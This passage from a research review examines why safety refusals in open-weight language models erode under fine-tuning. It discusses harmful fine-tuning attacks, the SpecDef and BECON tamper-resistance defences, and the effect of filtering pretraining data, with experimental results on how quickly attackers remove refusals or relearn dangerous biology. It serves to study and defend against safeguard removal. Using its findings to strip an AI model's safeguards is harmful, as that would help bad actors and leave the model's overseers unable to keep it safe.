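Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, reach a similar conclusion by studying the loss on harmful content. They report that the geometry of this loss is much the same before and after fine-tuning, and infer that safety has shifted to less influential parts of parameter space. They used this geometry to make fine-tuned models safer again without undoing what the models had learned.

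### Are a few conflicting examples to blame?

Some researchers blame the loss of safety on a few examples in harmless datasets whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, according to two published ranking methods. One compares each example's gradient with the gradient from harmful data, and the other detects outliers. All the results are for Llama-3.1.

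| Safety training | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra examples | 63.4% | 54.5% | 70.6% |

More than half of the harmful requests succeeded in every case. They conclude that conflict usually makes the damage worse, but that general drift is enough to cause it. Springer and colleagues would expect this, since a gradient that looks safe at the start can later turn towards safety-critical weights.

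But the ranking methods may be poor. Wang and colleagues tested methods from the same two earlier studies and found that neither ranked examples reliably. They got much better results by measuring how far each example's gradient pointed in a danger direction rather than a safety direction. When they trained Llama-3.1 with LoRA on 1,000 Alpaca examples, harmful requests succeeded 65.8% of the time with the riskiest group and 0.4% with the least risky. At least with LoRA, the choice of harmless examples can determine whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests.

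Their scores worked best when they measured the gradients at weights where safety was already sensitive to movement, such as a point partway through a fine-tuning run. When they measured the gradients at less sensitive weights, the riskiest group of Dolly examples they could find for Qwen3-8B raised the success rate to only 38%, compared with 71%. How dangerous an example is therefore depends on the model's current weights. Springer and colleagues' theory also implies this, but the experiment doesn't show that curvature is the reason.

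### The same distance with different damage

Guo and colleagues found that one change to the released Qwen model's weights raised the success rate of harmful requests by 56 percentage points but lowered MMLU accuracy by less than five. Both effects came from the same change, so the distance the weights moved can't alone explain why refusals suffered so much more. The explanation has to involve how strongly each behaviour depends on the weights that moved.

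*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) reports a related result for general abilities. Models whose weights moved similar L2 distances during training on a narrow task differed widely in how well they kept their broader skills. Many methods for stabilising training only slowed the decline. Models kept those skills while learning the task equally well only when their updates were turned towards directions of lower curvature.

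If researchers measure distance with Fisher information, movement in sensitive directions counts for more. That distance is by definition an estimate of how much the model's answers to safety-related requests have changed, so it can be used to predict how much a given change in the weights will damage safety. But it can't explain why training on maths problems or dialogue summaries should produce such a change.

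## Sharpening the loss without changing behaviour

If training dynamics make safety fragile, it should be possible to change how easily a model loses its refusals without changing its behaviour. Rosati and colleagues attempted this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* with SpecDef (spectral deformation), which rewrites a few of a model's weight matrices so that its answers stay the same but the loss becomes much more sharply curved. At high enough settings, the altered Llama-3.1-8B broke down within about ten steps of further training.

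### Stretching one matrix and adding another

Like any matrix, a weight matrix transforms a list of numbers by rotating it, stretching or shrinking it by a separate factor along each axis, and rotating it again. These factors are the matrix's singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.5 triples lengths along one direction and halves them along another. In symbols, W = U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V are the rotations and Σ contains the singular values.

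SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a number α and inserts a second matrix that shrinks the same directions by the same factor:

W′ = U T Σ Vᵀ and C = U T⁻¹ Uᵀ, so that C W′ = W

T contains α for the chosen directions and 1 for all the others. Apart from rounding errors, the pair gives the same output as W alone. Rosati and colleagues usually altered the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. Altering ten matrices in a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

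A toy model with two weights shows why this raises curvature. The model's output, cw, starts at 1, and training should raise it to 1.1. The loss is ½(cw − 1.1)². Multiplying w by α and dividing c by α leaves the output at 1.

| α | w | c | Largest curvature | Highest stable learning rate | Distance to the nearest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | about 1 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
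| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |

When w is large, a tiny change in c has a large effect on the output, so the gradient changes quickly as c moves.

Rosati and colleagues prove a similar result for whole networks. The largest curvature of a network's output is at least

a × σ₁ × b × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of one weight matrix, a and b are singular values of the parts of the calculation on either side of it, and the two angles measure how well the stretched directions line up with those parts. In a small three-layer network, raising σ₁ from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

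If either cosine is zero, the theorem guarantees nothing, so the choice of matrix matters. In one test, Rosati and colleagues altered a single matrix of Llama-3.1-8B and then trained the model on harmful examples. Altering an output or value matrix in an attention layer, which moves information between words, kept the harmfulness score at 6% or less. When they altered some other matrices instead, the score was about 55%.

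The theorem also concerns the curvature of the network's output, not of the loss. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to the loss while the model still fits the training examples badly, as it does at the start of harmful fine-tuning. The link between the two curvatures may weaken once the model fits the examples well.

### Steps that are too large or too small

The highest stable learning rate for the whole model depends on its sharpest direction, which SpecDef makes far sharper. At the highest stable rate in the last row of the table, a weight of around 0.02 elsewhere in the model, with a gradient of 0.0001, would move by 0.0000000002 per step. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are about ten times that far apart, so the weight would round back to its old value at every step.

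SpecDef is meant to leave an attacker with no workable step size, because any step large enough to teach the model anything also makes training diverge.

Rosati and colleagues measured the lower limit on the learning rate by trial. Unmodified Llama models never reached the goal within 510 steps at learning rates below 0.000001. But these runs may have failed because they were too short, not because of rounding. With the learning-rate schedule they describe, 510 steps at 0.0000001 could move a weight by only about 0.00003, half as far as the fastest successful runs at 0.00001 could have moved it.

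### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

SpecDef had almost no effect on what the model could do. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one percentage point.

Its effect on further training was much larger. The table shows results at a learning rate of 0.00001, averaged over three runs. As in the learning-rate tests, the two attacks were relearning dangerous biology and training on harmful questions and answers. Runs stopped when the score passed 60% or the model diverged, meaning its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) had doubled.

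| Multiplier | Biology: steps | Biology: final accuracy | Harmful examples: steps | Harmful examples: final harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 66% | 63 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 16 (all diverged) | 24% | 13 (some diverged) | 62% |
| 10,000 | 10 (all diverged) | 22% | 10 (some diverged) | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 (all diverged) | 20% | 10 (all diverged) | 3% |

They seem to have checked the models every ten steps, so a figure of 10 means the run had ended by the first check. Guessing would score 25% on the biology questions, so the altered models had learned nothing by the time they broke down.

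Refusals were harder to protect than the unlearning of biology. With a multiplier of 10,000, at least one of the three harmful runs did not diverge. It had stopped by step 10, so it must have passed 60% harmfulness, in far fewer steps than the unmodified model needed. The multiplier had to reach a million before every harmful run diverged at every learning rate tested.

The pattern was similar in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmful examples. The unmodified model took between 193 and 580 steps to pass 60% harmfulness, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, all runs diverged within ten steps at all three learning rates. With a multiplier of 1,000, runs at the lowest learning rate ended after an average of 16 steps instead of 580. Their average harmfulness was 67%, and not all of them had diverged.

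### Why a modest multiplier speeds up harmful training

In the toy model, an Adam step that moves c by 0.00001 changes the output by 0.00001 when α is 1, by 0.0001 when α is 10 and by 0.01 when α is 1,000. Up to a point, a larger multiplier can therefore help an attacker by acting like a higher learning rate. Beyond that point, each step overshoots and the model breaks, which can stop the attack.

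Rosati and colleagues expected this and say that small multipliers are not meant to protect a model. The effect can be large. The model protected with the noise defence had held out for 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate. After a modest SpecDef change that left its answers unchanged, more than 60% of its answers were harmful within about 40 steps, and training did not diverge.

This is some of the clearest evidence that training dynamics matter. The two versions of the noise-protected model behaved identically and contained the same knowledge, but the sharpened one lost its refusals at least 60 times faster. Rosati and colleagues found similar speed-ups in most of the other defended models they tried. They suspect that these defences worked by making the loss flat in the directions that harmful training has to move the weights, and that sharpening removed that flatness.

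### Optimizers that take curvature into account

Rosati and colleagues tested Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon on the biology questions, because an optimizer that measures curvature might cope with a sharpened loss by taking smaller steps only where the loss is sharp. All the Sophia runs diverged with a multiplier of 1,000, all the AdaHessian runs with 10,000 and all the Muon runs with 100,000. With a multiplier of 1,000, Muon became faster at its highest learning rate, averaging 140 steps instead of 316.

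In a network small enough for Rosati and colleagues to calculate the whole Hessian, most of the added curvature came from interactions between weights, which Sophia and AdaHessian ignore.

Newton's method uses the full Hessian, including the interactions between weights, but it works well only if the curvature changes slowly as the weights move. Rosati and colleagues argue that SpecDef often makes the curvature change faster, so even Newton's method should struggle. Their test of this is weak, because Newton's method already performed poorly in the small network. It classified only 62.5% of the points correctly before the change and 62.1% after it, and guessing scores about 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

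The results with Adam on the same network are better evidence. The researchers searched for the best learning rate separately before and after the change, and the best rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0000001. Accuracy after 1,000 passes fell from 81% to 65%, so the attacker did worse even when free to choose a much smaller step, at least within that number of passes.

### Did the change alter curvature or distance?

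SpecDef changes distances as well as curvature. In the toy model, the nearest solution is almost 700 times closer when α is 1,000 than when α is 1. In a real model, SpecDef could bring some unsafe weights closer and push others away, but Rosati and colleagues measured neither effect. Because SpecDef alters only a few matrices, it probably doesn't push the nearest unsafe weights much further away.

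The sped-up version of the noise-protected model suggests that at least some unsafe weights came closer. Adam limits the size of each step, so 40 steps at the lowest learning rate, most or all of them during warm-up, could move each weight by no more than about 0.00001. Without the SpecDef change, the model still refused after a run that could have moved each weight by 0.0013.

A follow-up offers another way to look at this. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, consider any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. If a matrix A turns the old weights into the new ones, then training the rescaled model with plain gradient descent has the same effect as training the original model by the rule

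new w = old w − η × P × ∇L(old w), with P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ

Suppose A multiplies one group of weights by 10 and divides another by 10. P then makes the first group's learning rate 100 times smaller and the second group's 100 times larger. Rescaling the weights is therefore equivalent to keeping them unchanged and changing the optimizer.

SpecDef fits this pattern if we compare the altered model with the original plus an extra layer that passes its input on unchanged. We can then describe the experiment in two equally valid ways. In one, the attacker uses an ordinary optimizer on a sharper loss, with different distances between the weights. In the other, the loss and distances stay the same, but the attacker uses a badly distorted optimizer.

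In the second description, the unsafe settings all stay exactly where they were, but plain gradient descent becomes much worse at reaching them, so greater distance can't be the reason. However, the two descriptions are exactly equivalent only for plain gradient descent, and the experiments on Llama used Adam.

Rosati and colleagues similarly conclude that the initial distance from the harmful goal hardly matters. They applied SpecDef to a model that had unlearned the biology and to one that had never unlearned it, which already answered 51% of the questions correctly. Both diverged at about the same multipliers. But a model that breaks within ten steps doesn't get far enough for the remaining distance to make a difference. In another test, the starting model did matter. Models unlearned with GradDiff diverged in every run with a multiplier of 1,000, whereas some of the other models did not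 diverge at the lowest learning rate.

### Divergence is not a long path

The theory predicts slow training, but in most of the Llama experiments, training destroyed the model. If the path were merely long, the loss would fall steadily but very slowly. In these runs, the first few steps were too large, and the model could no longer handle ordinary text. The image generator Stable Diffusion also broke. When the researchers altered 25 or more of its matrices with a multiplier of 10,000 and then tried to retrain it on a painting style it had unlearned, it produced only black images.

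For a defender, a model that breaks during fine-tuning may be as good as one that learns slowly, since the attacker wants a working model. But the breakage is less useful as evidence about why safety is fragile. The results show that the learning rates that normally remove refusals no longer work, but not how long fine-tuning would take to remove them at a rate low enough to be stable. The Llama runs did not go below 0.000001, the lowest rate at which the unmodified model learned in time.

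Evidence that training actually slows comes from much smaller networks, with layers six units wide. The researchers kept training stable by setting the learning rate to 0.1 divided by the curvature. Training took more steps as they increased the largest singular value from 1 to 50.

### Slowing harmful training alone

SpecDef obstructs all fine-tuning, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, described the method as a global lock on training for any later task. A customer who wanted to teach the model to summarise contracts would face the same obstruction as an attacker.

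The experiment shows that training dynamics can determine whether a model loses its refusals, because changing them was enough to change the outcome. It doesn't show that they are why ordinary models lose refusals so easily, since an obstacle to all learning would block harmful learning no matter what made the refusals fragile.

A more selective intervention would make harmful training slow and leave other training alone. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, attempt this with a method called BECON, which works on the loss for harmful data only. They start from a standard result about the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. With a suitable learning rate and a bowl-shaped loss, the squared distance to the solution after t steps is at most

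(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × the squared distance at the start

If κ is 1,000, this guarantees only that the squared distance falls to about 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. Like the step-count guarantees, it doesn't rule out much faster training, so Nguyen and colleagues call a high condition number necessary but not sufficient for slow training. Harmful training can still progress quickly if the loss is steep around the released weights.

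BECON therefore tries both to raise the condition number and to put the model on a plateau, where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. A short step of length ρ straight down the slope lowers the loss by about ρ × |∇L|. With a step of 0.01, shrinking the gradient's length from 2 to 0.1 reduces the drop in loss from about 0.02 to 0.001. Nguyen and colleagues report that their models resisted harmful fine-tuning and could still largely learn ordinary tasks. That would be better evidence than SpecDef that the dynamics of harmful training in particular matter.

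A plateau may not be a lasting obstacle, though. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that gradients in general depend on how the weights are scaled, so the plateau's gentle slope does too. A slope that is equally gentle in every direction would also hardly slow Adam. If Rosati and colleagues are right about the earlier defences, those relied on flatness too, and a mild sharpening was enough to undo much of their effect.

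### If fragility is only a matter of speed

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about SpecDef, or about any of a broad class of similar defences, can restore fast training with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. They conclude that slowing training can help prevent people from removing safeguards by accident and can deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but can't stop a determined, well-funded one.

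If safety is fragile only because training reaches unsafe weights quickly, defences of this type can make an attack require more training but can't make it impossible. The unsafe weights still exist, and so does the knowledge that makes them useful to an attacker. To prevent the attack, a defender would need to stop training from reaching those weights at all, or remove that knowledge from the model.

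Fine-tuning speed is also poor evidence of what a model knows. In the follow-up, Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights of a 6.9-billion-weight language model that had learned about dangerous biology in pretraining, without changing its answers. The median number of updates it needed to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions rose from 125 to 225. Only the scale of some weights had changed, but someone who saw only the slower runs might have concluded that the model knew less biology or that its weights were further from a solution.

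## Models that never learned the harmful material

SpecDef changed how a model learned but left its existing knowledge intact. The opposite experiment leaves a subject out of pretraining, then measures how quickly fine-tuning can teach it. If unsafe weights are close and easy to reach because of retained circuits, they should be farther away and harder to reach in a model that never formed those circuits.

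### A thin change on top of old abilities

The first evidence that fine-tuning leaves old circuits in place came from very small models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks mainly to count how often the letter a appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count b. The fine-tuning strings often or always contained exactly one more b than a, so a network could get those strings right by counting the a's and adding one. Many networks seem to have learned to do this. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 internal units was enough to make a network count a's again. The researchers called this kind of thin addition a "wrapper".

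Further training also restored the ability to count a's in networks that had once had it. This took 100 to 1,000 steps, or about 3,000 in less favourable cases. A network that had learned only to count b's needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's.

The same researchers repeated the comparison with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned some models to stop writing plot twists, pretrained another on stories without twists, and then trained all of them to write twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the models that wrote twists equally often before this final training.

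| Training steps | Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The model with no twists in pretraining learned more slowly but eventually caught up. These percentages all look like rounded sixteenths, so each was probably measured on only about 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps in the suppressed models and never got as low in the model without twists.

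Two months later, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a real safety method, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, while discouraging large changes from its original behaviour. They used it to lower GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The units that promote toxic words were almost unchanged, but the model activated them less. When the researchers made seven of these units easier to activate, toxicity rose to 0.458 and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

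Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, they found that quieting the 256 most toxic units explained only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. DPO had slightly shifted the activity of units throughout the model, and these shifts added up. In both accounts the toxic units remain in the model, so they can bring toxicity back even though quieting them is not the main way DPO reduces it.

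Both groups cite cosine similarities of about 0.99 between the weights before and after DPO as evidence that the weights barely moved. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two weight vectors with the same norm and a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that norm. Lee, Bai and colleagues also report an average difference in norm below 0.00001, which is better evidence of a small change. They suggest that DPO's penalty on drifting from the original behaviour keeps the changes small, so other kinds of safety training might alter the weights more.

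*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of safety training, mostly in small models trained on an artificial language, with some checks on Llama models. All three made small weight changes that mainly affected unsafe requests. The changes pushed the internal activity for those requests towards a matrix's null space, the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. The models processed other requests much as before.

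Newer models that have lost their refusals still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, which supports the general picture. But fine-tuning can restore a behaviour even when its circuit is damaged. After Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, harmful fine-tuning restored most of the ability to produce them.

### Why an intact circuit would speed up training

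A model with two weights shows how an old circuit could make a solution both nearer and easier to reach. Suppose b turns a request into an internal feature and a connects that feature to the answer. The output is a × b, training should raise it to 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradients are

for a: (ab − 1) × b

for b: (ab − 1) × a

If the feature is intact and only its connection is missing, b is 1 and a is 0. If the model has learned almost nothing, both are close to 0.

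| | Feature intact, connection missing | Almost nothing learned |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0.01, b = 0.01 |
| Length of the first gradient | 1 | 0.014 |
| Distance to the nearest solution | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| Steps to an output of 0.9 at learning rate 0.1 | 15 | 59 |

For the model that has learned almost nothing, the solution is 1.7 times as far away, but gradient descent takes about four times as many steps to reach it. Each weight's gradient depends on the size of the other weight, so when both weights are tiny, both gradients are small and the weights change slowly.

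Adam would shrink this gap because its steps don't depend on the size of the gradient. An optimizer that moved both weights by a fixed amount at each step would need only about 1.6 times as many steps for the second model. Most of the fine-tuning experiments on language models used Adam or AdamW, so in practice a stronger gradient is probably not the main advantage of an old circuit.

A gradient that is more consistent across examples may matter more. If a model already has a feature that responds to many harmful requests, examples of compliance all push that feature's connection to the output in the same direction, and the steps add up. Without a shared feature, different examples push the weights in different directions, and their gradients partly cancel out. None of the filtering studies described below measured this consistency, so the mechanism is plausible but not established.

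### Filtering biology out of pretraining

Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, according to studies cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A developer might therefore prevent harmful circuits from forming by removing the relevant text from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology related to biological weapons. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice question set that Rosati and colleagues also used.

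They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a trained classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Running the search and the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

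Researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models trained on filtered data knew much less of the targeted biology than one trained on unfiltered data, and did about as well on other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, at a learning rate of 0.00002. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models protected after pretraining.

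The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on unwanted text. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking hid the biology about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles then quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models none of the missing biology. The image classifiers that had never seen the forgotten aeroplanes behaved like the filtered models, because harmless training can bring back only what a model has already learned.

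The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, and four such runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that collecting good training text would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than getting enough computing power.

### A later test with a different result

Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned the strongly filtered model at different learning rates and overcame its resistance much sooner. The goal was again 60% accuracy on the biology questions.

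| Model | Accuracy at the start | Steps at learning rate 0.00001 | Steps at learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly filtered model | 40.8% | not reached in 510 (47.6%) | 126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |

At the lower rate, the filtered model looks at least 25 times as resistant as Llama. At the higher rate, it is about 13 times as resistant as Llama, but only about twice as resistant as the slowest of the nine models that received some protection after pretraining.

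The failed run probably exaggerates the effect of filtering. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered version of this model does not learn effectively at rates below 0.00001, so the run used about the lowest rate that could have worked. The most each weight could move, calculated by summing the learning rates over the steps, was also similar, at about 0.0026 in the failed run and 0.0028 in the successful ones, so the failed run may have ended just short of success.

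Llama is also a poor control because it has a different design, was trained on different data and started with a higher score. Some of the gap may therefore come from these differences rather than from the missing biology. The right comparison is the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained alongside the filtered one, but Rosati and colleagues do not report how many steps that model needed.

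The attack that succeeded in 126 steps taught different things from the one that failed after 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions in the same format as the test. At six questions per step, Rosati and colleagues' model saw about 750 questions, which are unlikely to have taught it all the facts behind the separate test questions. It may have learned to guess better. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, which is more than the filtered model scored at the start and only slightly less than it scored after the failed run.

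O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models by having them rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at chance on that version. The later result is therefore weak evidence that the filtered model regained dangerous knowledge quickly, but it shows how much the measured resistance depends on the test and the learning rate.

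### When missing text is not enough

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the safeguard that has proved hardest to remove so far. But Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) found that filtered models can catch up with unfiltered ones very quickly. They trained models with up to about a billion weights and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the training text. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted that text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

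The largest filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues had used 3,000 times as much text in their attack. A model can't learn much medicine from one novel's worth of papers, but it can learn their vocabulary and style, which also makes the text easier to predict. Some medical text had probably escaped the filter too. Even so, a model can quickly learn a subject it has hardly seen, perhaps because it can reuse general features from related subjects.

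Glarou and Jaggi made models more resistant by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps on the filtered text, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed medical documents. They compared this with RMU, an unlearning method they applied to the filtered model after pretraining. The losses in the table are relative to the unfiltered model with 1.03 billion weights.

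| Treatment | Extra loss on medical questions before the attack | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The RMU model started with the highest loss on medical questions, but the suppressed model needed 14 times as many tokens to catch up. So a model's initial performance on a subject is a poor predictor of how much training it will need to learn that subject.

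A smaller experiment, on a model with 113 million weights, shows this even more clearly. Glarou and Jaggi let the ordinary and suppressing steps either share the optimizer's running averages of past gradients or keep separate ones. Sharing them raised the extra loss on PubMed text from 0.47 to 10.99. But both versions caught up after about 1.6 times as many tokens as filtering alone required, because nearly all the additional loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps.

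Glarou and Jaggi leave open why suppression works. It might remove medical knowledge the model would otherwise have picked up from the remaining text, or organise the model's features in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. It could also leave the knowledge in place but weaken the gradient that fine-tuning uses to recover it, as some earlier defences may have done. Rescaling the weights without changing the model's answers could help distinguish these possibilities. If relearning then became much faster, the suppression probably relied on a weak gradient.

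Teaching a model false information worked less well than suppression. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers rewritten to be full of errors to the final phase of pretraining. This didn't convincingly increase resistance, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false papers still familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess. If so, text can build reusable features even when its claims are false.

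### Filtering changes distance and dynamics together

Even a perfect filtering experiment could not show whether distance or training dynamics matters more. Removing text changes every later step of pretraining, so the filtered and unfiltered models end up at different points in parameter space, with different features and different curvature around them. The nearest weights that encode the missing biology may be further from the filtered model, harder for gradient descent to find, or both.

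The runs by Rosati and colleagues are consistent with a large difference in distance. At a learning rate of 0.00003, Llama reached 60% after steps that could have moved each weight by at most about 0.00003. The limit for the filtered model was about 0.0028, nearly 90 times as much. These are upper limits, though, and the filtered model may have reached a nearby solution indirectly. None of the filtering studies discussed here measured the distance from a filtered model to the nearest weights that encode knowledge of the missing subject.

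A filtered model also has more to learn. If a model already knows the biology, an attacker's fine-tuning only has to change how the model uses it, but a filtered model must also learn many separate facts. That would take more examples even if the loss sloped smoothly towards a nearby solution. Comparing models that start out equally unable to do the task avoids this problem. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, two such copies learned Korean at different speeds. This result supports the retained-circuits idea more directly than filtering does, although it doesn't show whether the faster copy started closer to a solution or whether gradient descent could reach one more easily from there.

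### Missing knowledge and missing refusals

O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction training in *Deep Ignorance*, so their models had no refusal behavior for fine-tuning to remove. They tested the models' knowledge of certain facts, not whether the models would comply with harmful requests. An attacker needs a model that both complies and has the knowledge to give useful answers, and these results concern only the knowledge.

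Filtering probably does much less to stop fine-tuning from making a model willing to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, which were pretrained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

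This makes sense if compliance relies on circuits that the model also uses for harmless work. A model learns to follow instructions, explain procedures and write fluently from almost everything it reads, so no filter could remove these abilities without ruining the model. If safety training only blocks them when a request seems harmful, a few examples could unblock them, no matter how carefully the developer had filtered the biology data.

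The filtered models kept the general skills needed to use harmful information. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the models did well on the kind of biology question they struggled with unaided. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

A filtered model with ordinary safety training would therefore probably stop refusing after about as much fine-tuning as any other model, but then give vague or wrong answers about the missing subject. Whether that makes it unsafe depends on the request. Insults and threatening letters require no rare knowledge, so the model could still write them. Ten fine-tuning examples might be enough to make it comply with those requests and with requests for specialised biology, but they could hardly teach it the biology it lacks.

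Researchers could test this with the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. They would give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same safety training, fine-tune both on a few harmful examples from subjects other than biology, and measure separately how often each model complies and how accurate its answers are. If both versions began complying after the same number of steps, the missing biology circuits would not affect how easily fine-tuning removes refusals.
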